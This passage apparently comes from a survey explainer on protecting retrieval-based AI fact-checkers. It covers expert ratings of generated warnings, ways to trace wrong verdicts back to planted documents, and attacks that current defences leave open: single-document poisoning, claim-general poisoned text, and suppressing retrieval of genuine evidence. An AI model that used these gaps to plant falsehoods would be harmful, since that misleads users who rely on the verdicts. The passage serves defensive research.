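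Human specialists also rated how useful they thought the warnings would be to social media users. The average rating was 4.22 out of 5, and the specialists considered 75% of the warnings helpful. These ratings don't show whether readers who saw the warnings would believe fewer falsehoods.

### Tracing a wrong verdict to its source

If planted text gets through, the operators of a fact-checker can try to find and remove it. Wei and colleagues describe methods that trace a wrong answer back to the documents probably responsible for it. Another method examines a language model's internal activity for signs of planted evidence when the text itself looks normal. Tracing can protect later users, but only after somebody notices that a verdict is wrong, which a convincing justification may make harder.

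The survey also lists attacks for which Wei and colleagues found no targeted defence in misinformation research. These include planting a single document, writing text that works for many different claims, and stopping the retriever from finding the genuine evidence. For single documents, researchers may need tests more than new ideas, since RobustRAG's method of limiting each passage's influence applies in principle. The method helps much less when an attacker hides the genuine evidence, because processing passages in separate groups can't recover facts that the retriever never found.
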